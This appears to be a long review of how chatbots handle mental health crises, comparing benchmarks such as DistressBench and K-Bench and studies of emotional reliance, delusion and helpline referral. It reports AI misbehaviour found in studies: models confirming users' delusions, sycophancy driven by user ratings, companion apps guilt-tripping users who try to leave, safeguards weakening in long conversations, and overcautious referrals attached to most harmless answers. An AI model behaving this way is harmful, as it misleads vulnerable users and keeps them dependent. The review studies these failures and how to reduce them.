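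- If the user's difficulties are at least moderate, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or approve of the behaviour.

A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply, such as whether the message shows signs of a crisis. For a sixteenth question, a plain text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Software then applies rules to the answers, so the same answers always lead to the same verdict. The software can let the reply through, add a line recommending professional help, or replace the whole reply with a standard message.

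Lyu and colleagues compared this system with a simpler one, in which the same language model read the rules and judged each reply directly. The two systems reached the same verdict in only 104 of 294 conversations. The direct judge called for adding a crisis resource to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one, even though the same model, in a separate check, detected a resource in 54 of those 55. The first system cannot make this mistake because it uses a text search to check for resources.

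The rule-based system had a different weakness. It demanded a crisis resource in 39 of 81 cases that did not need one, compared with 23 for the direct judge. Each system missed 2 of the 13 real violations. Whenever the language model could not establish a fact, the software defaulted to the worst case. On 500 borderline health questions, most of them probably harmless, the system replaced 16% of the replies and added a referral to another 73%. Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for users. People who see a referral under nearly every answer may learn to skip it, even when they need it. Fixed rules look more useful for narrow facts that software can check exactly, such as whether a crisis number is present and correct.

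### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed test of crisis replies so far. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. The conversations cover 23 kinds of situation, from loneliness and grief to psychosis and the aftermath of a suicide attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others.

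Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria. One criterion might be to acknowledge the user's pain without treating hopelessness as a fact, and another to give the number of the 988 Lifeline. A clinician weights each criterion from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. The checklists contain 6,901 criteria in total.

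Three language models decide separately whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority view counts. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

*S* = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. If a checklist had three criteria with weights of 18, 12 and 10, a reply that met only the first two would earn 30 of 40 points, or 75%. In longer conversations only the last reply counts, and an empty reply scores zero. A model's overall score is its average over all the conversations, each run three times.

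The panel's judgments seem reliable for individual criteria. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with each of three clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.73 versus 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The median model scored 71.4%. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the worst, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%. Replies the clinicians prepared scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the checklists in front of them and the models did not. Their score shows that the criteria can be met, but not how well a counsellor would do without the checklists. The median model met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations, and the best model did so in 40.4%.

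| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best on criteria that only required them to avoid doing something wrong. De-escalation, which here means giving the user practical steps that reduce distress, was much harder. Several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. A reply that only acknowledges the user's pain may leave them just as overwhelmed.

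The very low figure for disclaimers is less worrying. The instructions for drafting the checklists called for a disclaimer in every conversation, even when a clinician would not have thought of one. The clinicians later gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight.

### From recognising a crisis to acting on it

Rein and colleagues also found 36,337 scored conversations in which the model met every criterion for recognising the distress. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the model then missed at least one criterion for crisis resources. The researchers call this the recognition-action gap, and it ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

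The model missed a resource in a third of these conversations. The researchers examined 200 of those and found that in 94.5% the model had still encouraged the user at some point to contact another person or service. It never did so in the other 5.5%, which would be about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. More often, its advice was general where the clinician had asked for a particular service or safety step. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had suggested help earlier but left it out of the last reply.

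Even smaller failures in a reply matter to someone who cannot think clearly. Advice to "reach out to someone" leaves the user to work out whom to contact and how, and a phone number given three messages ago may no longer be on the screen.

Models also did not do noticeably better as the danger grew. The average score was 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves or someone else and 71.9% when they were already acting. A clinician would expect responses to improve clearly as the danger grew, though this comparison is rough because the checklists differ between conversations.

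To find out whether models were unable to write the missing parts, the researchers showed 22 of them one of their own failed replies beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion. They asked which message was better to send and, separately, which met the criterion. In failures that accounted for 85% of the lost points, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consistently choose it as the better message. Failures in which it could not identify that reply accounted for only about 4%. Style explained part of this, because models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it (34.0%, up from 10.4%).

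Different training might therefore close much of the gap without a more capable model, if the clinicians' checklists are right. But model outputs often included reasons for leaving out a resource, and in some conversations a counsellor might agree that a phone number could come later.

Claude Fable 5, which the researchers accessed through an API, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of runs. The rate was 34.2% in runs where the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% in the suicide planning category. This pattern suggests a filter that reacts more to angry or chaotic language than to danger. The researchers could not tell who operated the filter, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored all of these empty replies as safe.

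### Why K-Bench scores are higher

K-Bench reports much better results than DistressBench. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations, with different system prompts and reasoning settings. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the patient in 200 scenarios of up to 20 turns. In 160 of them, the patient was at risk from suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes from several at once. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. The average score barely fell, from 96.8 in the mildest cases to 96.4 in those with imminent danger.

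A model that talks well but is slow to arrange help can do well on K-Bench and poorly on DistressBench, mainly because the two tests count different things. Much of the K-Bench score comes from qualities that nearly all models now have, such as a supportive tone and respect for boundaries. If a conversation reaches its limit before the model gets to safety planning or a referral, K-Bench leaves those items out of the score, while DistressBench marks a missing step as a failure.

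The weakest area in K-Bench was risk exploration, which means asking how immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what might protect the person. The average score was 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. Similarly, Nepal and colleagues found that models in their scripted conversations rarely asked what was stopping a user from seeking help. Answering a good question takes little effort from a distressed user, and the model can use the answer to decide which kind of help to offer first.

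K-Bench has weaknesses too. It used GPT-4o both to play the patients and to grade the conversations. GPT-4o's grades matched the clinicians' agreed ratings on 94.2% of items, which is reassuring. The evidence that the simulated patients were realistic is weaker, because the researchers compared them with 50 real conversations from which they had excluded anyone at risk. The simulated patients may sound natural when discussing everyday worries but less so in a crisis.

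### When distress emerges in passing

Both tests involve users who mainly want to talk about their problems. In real life, someone may mention poor sleep while asking for a recipe and a missed class while asking for help with a message. In a November 2026 study, Peart and colleagues tested whether models notice such a pattern.

They scripted a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and wrote nine sets of five worrying remarks, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. In one version, all five remarks came in the last message. In the other, the user made one remark every five turns, ending with the final message. Two community mental health workers set the minimum acceptable response for each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. With one small exception, the workers expected the same response whether the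 remarks came together or apart.

| Model | Met the standard, remarks in one message | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Four of the six models almost never met the standard when the remarks were spread out. Still, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of these conversations, but usually more weakly than the support workers wanted.

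The study scored only the last reply, so a model that expressed concern at turn 16 but not at turn 21 received no credit. The models also ran without system prompts or the other safety layers of a finished product. The judge was an Anthropic model, which might have favoured the two Anthropic models tested. One of the researchers checked 80 of its ratings without knowing how the remarks had been presented and agreed closely with them, so bias is unlikely to explain such large differences.

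Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' behaviour guides may explain part of the gap, since a model that must stick to the user's request is less likely to interrupt a recipe. They did not test this, and both Claude models also responded more weakly to scattered remarks. Whatever the cause, a user who never asks for help depends on the model to connect the remarks.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

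A 21-turn conversation is still short for someone who confides in a chatbot every night. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but much later give an answer that broke its rules.

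This happens partly because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. After dozens of exchanges in which it has agreed that things are hopeless, another reply that agrees fits best. Anthropic compares changing direction at that point to steering a ship that is already moving. Warning signs also get lost among other material. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which models flagged suicidal statements less reliably the later the statements appeared in a therapy transcript. Companies have presumably also trained and tested their models more on short exchanges, because these are much more common.

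It is hard to measure how fast this happens. In DistressBench, models averaged 68.5% in conversations with several user messages and 74.2% in those with one, but the longer conversations may simply have been harder. Clinicians also rated the safety of each reply, but they agreed hardly more than chance would predict, so their ratings could not show where conversations began to go wrong. In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to make one Google model misbehave and succeeded in 18. These failures came under deliberate pressure, so they do not show how often ordinary long conversations fail.

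Anthropic's results from December 2025 show how much a test with single messages can miss. The company ran three tests without its system prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation, some of which had gone wrong | 36% | 91% |

The figures are the share of appropriate responses. The two models scored almost the same on single messages, but the older one did far worse once a conversation was under way. For the last test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared as feedback, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, and had the newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. The tests used different conversations, so the 91% doesn't mean that rescuing a bad conversation is easier than handling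 a new one well.

Opus 4.5 shows that training can make a model better at changing course. Another option is to have a second model read the transcript and draft the crisis reply, since it would have no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. None of these tests covered this option.

### Newer models are not always safer

OpenAI's safety report *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model before and after an October 2025 update, using deliberately difficult prompts. The model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.93 for replies to possible delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.87 to 0.93 for replies to messages about self-harm intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in a separate measure, the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91%.

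Some of these gains did not last in GPT-5.1 Instant, released a month later. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.88 on delusions, psychosis and mania, although it rose slightly on self-harm. The addendum's scores measure the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI prohibits. They give little information about whether a reply helped, which is where DistressBench found the larger shortfall.

Results in more recent system cards are also mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. These results cover many kinds of harm, not just suicide. The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger emerges from the context instead of an explicit request.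 GPT-5.5 did so badly in this kind of case in the study by Peart and colleagues, but OpenAI's claim doesn't show that Astra would pass their test.

A new model version can score higher on a crisis test without giving better replies. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% on DistressBench and Fable 5 scored 69.4%, but only because Fable 5.1 returned fewer empty replies. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%. Companies therefore need to repeat their crisis tests with every release and report empty replies separately from the quality of the replies.

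### How long the reply should be

A long reply has more chances to meet the criteria on a checklist. When Rein and colleagues compared replies to the same conversation, longer ones tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). The top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. Reading 747 words takes about three minutes at an ordinary speed. Acute stress makes it harder to work with several pieces of information at once, so a high-scoring reply may be too much for the person it is meant to help.

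Suppose that a user writes late at night, "i cant do this anymore. they'd all be better off without me." An overloaded reply might read:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Feeling like a burden is very common in depression, and it doesn't reflect how others see you. I'm not a therapist, but you could call or text 988, contact your doctor in the morning, look for a local support group or talk to someone you trust. In the meantime, it might help to breathe slowly, drink some water, write down three things you can see and go for a short walk. You could also make a safety plan with your warning signs, coping strategies and contacts. Would you like help with that, or would you prefer to tell me what happened today?

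Nothing in this reply is harmful, and nearly every sentence could satisfy some criterion. But it gives the user four sources of help to compare, four exercises to remember, a plan to consider and a choice of topics. It also never asks whether they are thinking about suicide. A simpler reply might be:

> That sounds unbearable. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight? You can call or text 988 right now, and you can keep writing to me while you do.

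This reply asks a direct question and offers one action. The breathing exercise, the advice to see a doctor and the safety plan can come later, depending on the user's answer. A test that scores only one reply would penalise the model for leaving them out, even if the model covered them all over the next few messages.

High scores and short replies conflict less than it first appears. Length correlated most strongly with compassion scores (0.40) and much less with crisis-resource scores (0.19). The recognition-action gap was 36.5% among the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% among the longest, so hundreds of extra words did little to get users to the right service. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They warn that the adjustment probably overcorrects, because a useful safety plan takes more words.

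A reply's score is also only weakly related to whether a clinician would send it. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not send. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

A fairer test would score several short replies together and deduct points for each extra task or choice they give the user. None of these studies measured what distressed people read, remembered or did after a reply. A trial could compare a long reply with a short one that offers the same first step, and count how many people take it. Until someone runs such a trial, a short first reply is the better default. It should start with the most important step, because the user may close the app before the second reply arrives.

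## Emotional reliance, delusion and very long conversations

Chatbots can harm users gradually, without any single message that a detector would flag. A user may come to depend on a chatbot, or develop a false belief with its encouragement, over weeks of conversations that each seem reasonable at the time. The most common safeguards against this rely on users to monitor their own use, but the conversations may already have changed their judgment.

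### Break reminders and other prompts

ChatGPT has had break reminders since August 2025. OpenAI asks users whether this is a good time for a break, in a pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful" (*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). OpenAI found that many teenagers paused after seeing a reminder, but it had no comparison group. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objects that users can easily ignore such messages.

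Gambling companies have used pop-ups for much longer. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which slot machine players saw plain information or questions about their own play, such as whether they needed to think about a break. The questions had more effect on what players thought and did. OpenAI's reminder is also a question, which is probably the better choice, but a user for whom the conversation is the best part of the day can honestly answer no.

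*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) proposes self-assessment tools and charts of a user's emotional reliance over time. Such a chart would be more relevant than a clock, but the user would still have to look at it and recognize a problem.

Some laws require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that this prevents attachment. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them. For someone isolated, the reminder could make the loneliness worse. Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, but they identify a weakness in the idea that users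 become attached because they forget the chatbot isn't human.

### Time spent and loneliness

Break reminders treat a long session as a warning sign. A randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gives limited support to this idea. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

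People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time spent chatting, so lonely people may have chatted more. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

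The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and an average over 981 volunteers can easily hide such users.

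Most people do not seem to get hooked on companion chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers gave some volunteers a companion chatbot and others word games, then asked four weeks after the study whether they had gone back to them. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had gone back to the chatbot and 40 to the word games. A reminder aimed at everyone will therefore mostly reach people who don't need it.

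A reminder based on long sessions may also miss some people who depend on a chatbot. Someone who opens the app forty times a day for three minutes would never see it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may reveal dependence better than session length. The subject of the conversation is not a reliable sign either. Among heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial, conversations on non-personal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics.

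### Expecting to recognise a crisis

Users often have their own rule for when to stop relying on a chatbot. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. Nine of them would not rely on a chatbot in a crisis, which they thought called for a person. One woman said that if she were actively suicidal, she would phone her doctor.

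Their accounts suggest that this line is hard to keep. Two of the nine also described turning to a chatbot at very bad moments. One wanted something instant when in "fight or flight", and the other was desperate but did not want to lean on her friends. The woman who would phone her doctor had started using AI because she faced about a four-month wait for professional help.

The participants imagined a crisis during a calm interview, when the hot-cold empathy gap makes predictions least reliable. The rule also works only if they can tell that a crisis has begun. One participant recognised this and said that a suicidal person may not have "the insight to accept". Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who are among the most likely to lose that insight.

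### How replies change the user's judgment

In cases of emotional reliance or delusion, the user needs to judge a situation that includes the chatbot, and the chatbot also influences the user's opinion of that situation. The best evidence from real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. It used Claude models to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

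About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The chatbot rarely invented the false belief. More often, the user voiced a suspicion, the chatbot emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In most of the groups of conversations examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, and users seldom checked their beliefs against any other source. Many users asked the chatbot itself whether they were imagining things.

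The researchers also found signs that some users had acted on what the chatbot told them. People who had sent a partner or relative messages written by the chatbot often regretted it, sometimes immediately. Most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, even after ending relationships or losing money. The recipient's reaction to a bad message can alert the user to the mistake, but a user with a delusion can dismiss a relative's worry by seeing the relative as part of the conspiracy.

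Reliance also weakens self-monitoring, because users may leave even small decisions to the chatbot. Some users with severe reliance asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and a person in that state may well ask the chatbot whether to take the suggested break.

The figures are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed a belief that developed over several weeks of separate chats.

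### A test with delusional users

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a delusion changes how a chatbot responds to distress. They developed 30 fictional characters from 40 public reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. Each character was based on one of three themes: emotional dependence on an AI, belief in a conscious or godlike AI, or a spiritual mission.

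A language model played each person in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to mild and then moderate distress, and finally to thoughts of harming themselves or someone else. Every conversation had a matched version with the same stages of distress but no delusion. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Another model judged whether each reply confirmed the delusion and whether it directed the user to professional or social support.

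| Chatbot | Replies that at least partly confirmed the delusion | Suggestions of support, compared with distress alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | under 5% | more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 5% | more |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | more |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B | 53–61% | fewer |

The drop was largest for OLMo, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the last four turns, when the danger was greatest, it suggested support in 37.2% of replies to users without a delusion and 8.3% of replies to users with one.

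The weaker models had detected the distress. When the researchers told the chatbots to rate the user's distress before replying, they recognised at least 88% of these late messages as distressed, with or without a delusion. Rein and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising distress and acting on it in DistressBench, but here the user's story widened the gap.

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that a chatbot builds up "narrative debt" each time it accepts part of the user's story, until suggesting a doctor would contradict everything it has written. Longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer suggestions of support when the user was delusional (−0.44), but not when the user was only distressed (+0.26). The narrative debt explanation is plausible, but a correlation cannot establish it.

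Telling a chatbot to assess distress first did not reduce its agreement with delusions. The only instruction that clearly did was to check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to reply. This depended on the model's ability to spot a delusion. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the messages that contained only distress. A company that builds an app on a small model would probably do better to use a stronger model for this check.

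The people in the study were fictional, and 16 turns is very short compared with the months of use in some real cases. The study also left out delusions of persecution, a common kind. The failing models were small or fairly old, so their results are weak evidence about the best open models of late 2026. The good results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are more useful because they show that a chatbot can take a frightened person seriously without agreeing with the delusion.

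### Training on user approval

Users' judgment also affects a chatbot during training, long before a crisis. Companies collect people's ratings of replies and often use them to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like. They then use its predictions as rewards when training the chatbot. If people like agreement, the chatbot can become sycophantic, meaning it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

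People seem to like sycophantic replies. Platformer describes a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed personal situations with chatbots. Those who received sycophantic replies rated them more highly and trusted the chatbot more, but they also felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too agreeable. The company later wrote that the model had sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. OpenAI changed how it uses feedback and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer at the time.

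Sharma and colleagues examined the same problem in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which the user had already adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users, under the chatbot's influence, had judged or acted against their own values, which they often regretted. User ratings can therefore help a company find harm that users notice, but they also favor some responses whose harm users don't notice.

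The researchers then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and had the model choose the best. The replies it chose were problematic about as often as randomly selected ones. A company that wants less sycophancy therefore has to reward non-sycophantic replies separately, even if some users like the result less.

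A safeguard based on user approval still depends on users' judgment, even if that is not obvious. Someone who never sees a break reminder may still talk to a chatbot that other users' ratings have made more agreeable, including ratings from people who were delusional at the time.

### Training for less attachment and more pushback

A company can instead train the chatbot not to encourage emotional reliance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) experimentally compared AI that sought a relationship with AI that avoided one. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking version, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also emotional, the figure was one in 11. The statistical evidence for the one-in-23 figure is modest (p = 0.025), but the experiment varied the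 AI's behaviour directly, whereas the OpenAI and MIT trial did not directly vary the time people spent with the chatbot.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in this way for its October 2025 update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 50% to 97%, as scored by an automated grader. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies. In roughly a quarter of cases, they disagreed about whether a reply was desirable. None of these figures measures whether users became less reliant.

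OpenAI's example of a good reply shows how difficult the task is. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model answers that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them, and then asks what makes these conversations feel easier than talking to people. Platformer's Casey Newton objected that this question invites the user to keep chatting and to compliment the chatbot. The objection is fair, but the question could also reveal what keeps the user from confiding in anyone else, which chatbots rarely ask about. A better version would ask about the people instead of the chatbot.

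Sycophancy is hard for a chatbot to correct once a conversation contains it, but apparently much easier to avoid. In late 2025, Anthropic tested correction in the same way as for suicide and self-harm, by having its models continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. But in simulated conversations that they handled from the start, all three scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

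Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off with warmth. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The trade-off may not be fixed, since GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Haiku 4.5 in the delusion study but less dismissive of the user's feelings (0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2). The size of that difference is uncertain because people's ratings of dismissiveness matched the judging model's only moderately.

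Sudden pushback can also hurt users. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved for it and stopped using it. Companies should probably introduce such changes gradually and explain them.

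### Letting users leave

A simpler measure is to stop chatbots from trying to keep people from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps after a short chat. Five replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies made users feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something they would miss, or role-played holding them back by the arm. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never replied manipulatively, which suggests that the behaviour is a design choice.

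The team then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Among a sample of those who replied to a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite.

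A minute and a half is not much, and these were paid volunteers who were new to the chatbot. Someone attached to a companion may find it harder to leave. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that expressed needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One user had to keep assuring her companion that she loved him. There are also obstacles outside the conversation. Character.AI showed users who tried to delete their accounts a message about losing "the love we shared", according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

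Removing these tactics requires no action from the user and takes away nothing of value. But it cannot help a person who never tries to leave, and only 11.5% of Flourish conversations contained a goodbye.

### Starting with a fresh context

If a chatbot's earlier replies make it harder to correct, it could help to have the chatbot answer without seeing them. One way is to start a new conversation when the current one reaches a certain length.

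The safety of the new conversation would depend heavily on what it carries over from the old one. When Aquilina and colleagues had chatbots summarise the conversation before each reply, the chatbots became less likely to suggest support. The summary probably repeated the delusion as part of the story. A short note that the user has described being followed and has not slept would be safer than a summary of who is following them and why. Memory features could undo the benefit by bringing the old story back, and some users will bring it back themselves. Sharma and colleagues found people who kept "memory files" to preserve a chatbot partner's identity from one conversation to the next.

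A fresh context may also require a distressed person to explain everything again. It seems better suited to a growing delusion than to grief or suicidal thoughts, where the earlier conversation helps the chatbot understand what is wrong.

### Enforced pauses and the loss of support

An enforced pause closes the chat for a while whether or not the user agrees. Gambling research suggests that the length of the pause matters. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reports that a forced 90-second break after an hour's play did not reduce gambling among 7,190 people in Norway. On a European site that imposed a 60-minute break after ten deposits in a day, the share of British players who stopped gambling that day because of the break rose from 0.1% to 45%.

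Breaks of 15 minutes also seem to work. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* found that they kept players away disproportionately longer than breaks of 90 seconds or five minutes, and that players did not bet more afterwards to compensate. But *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, a randomised experiment, found that most of the benefit disappeared when the operator went back to 90 seconds. Players had not learned to stop by themselves. That matters less in a crisis, where a measure may only need to work for a few hours.

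The comparison with gambling is limited because a chatbot, unlike a slot machine, may be the only thing a distressed person can talk to. In the Anthropic study, about a quarter of the conversations with marked reliance came from people whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Chatbots can also provide real comfort. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better, but many isolated users have no such peer. A pause could therefore cut someone off just after they disclose suicidal thoughts, and teach them not to do so again.

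This is a strong argument against pausing the chat whenever a classifier detects a crisis, and against any timer that ignores what the user is writing. It is a weaker argument against pausing only one part of the conversation. A chatbot can stop developing a delusion or playing a romantic partner and still keep the user company by talking about their fear, their lack of sleep and who could come over.

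Mania is the hardest case. Loss of sleep can worsen it, so pausing the chat for several hours at night might help the user more than another careful reply. But a pause might also send the user to a different chatbot that has no record of the past week. Until someone tests such pauses with people at risk, a company has better grounds for changing what its chatbot writes than for pausing it.

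## Getting a user from the chat to a crisis service

The largest chatbots now respond to suicidal messages with helpline details. The few published figures suggest that most users who see these details do not use them.

### From the classifier to the counsellor

| Step | Who acts | What it requires of the user | Why people drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier fires | company | nothing beyond what they have already written | they hinted, or used words it does not know |
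| A banner appears | company | nothing | few do |
| The user reads it | user | noticing it and seeing that it applies to them | narrowed attention; "my problems aren't serious enough" |
| The user chooses a service | user | comparing options | too many to weigh up |
| The user makes contact | user | wanting help and leaving the chat | fear of the police, of judgment or of being a burden |
| The user waits | user | staying on the line | the urge to talk passes, or they lose hope |
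| The user explains everything again | user | repeating a painful disclosure to a stranger | exhaustion or shame |

Five of the seven steps depend on the user. If, for illustration, 70% of people got through each of those steps, only 17% would complete all five. Removing one step would raise that figure to 24%, while persuading 80% of people to take it would raise the figure only to 19%. A shorter route may therefore help more than a better-worded banner.

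Anthropic's version follows this design closely. A classifier on Claude.ai, separate from the model that writes the replies, scans conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it also reacts to fiction centred on these themes and to users who want to help someone else. The site then shows a banner with services from ThroughLine, a company whose directory lists more than 1,500 helplines and similar services in over 170 countries. The services shown depend on the user's location, so someone in the United States sees the 988 Lifeline and someone in Britain sees Samaritans.

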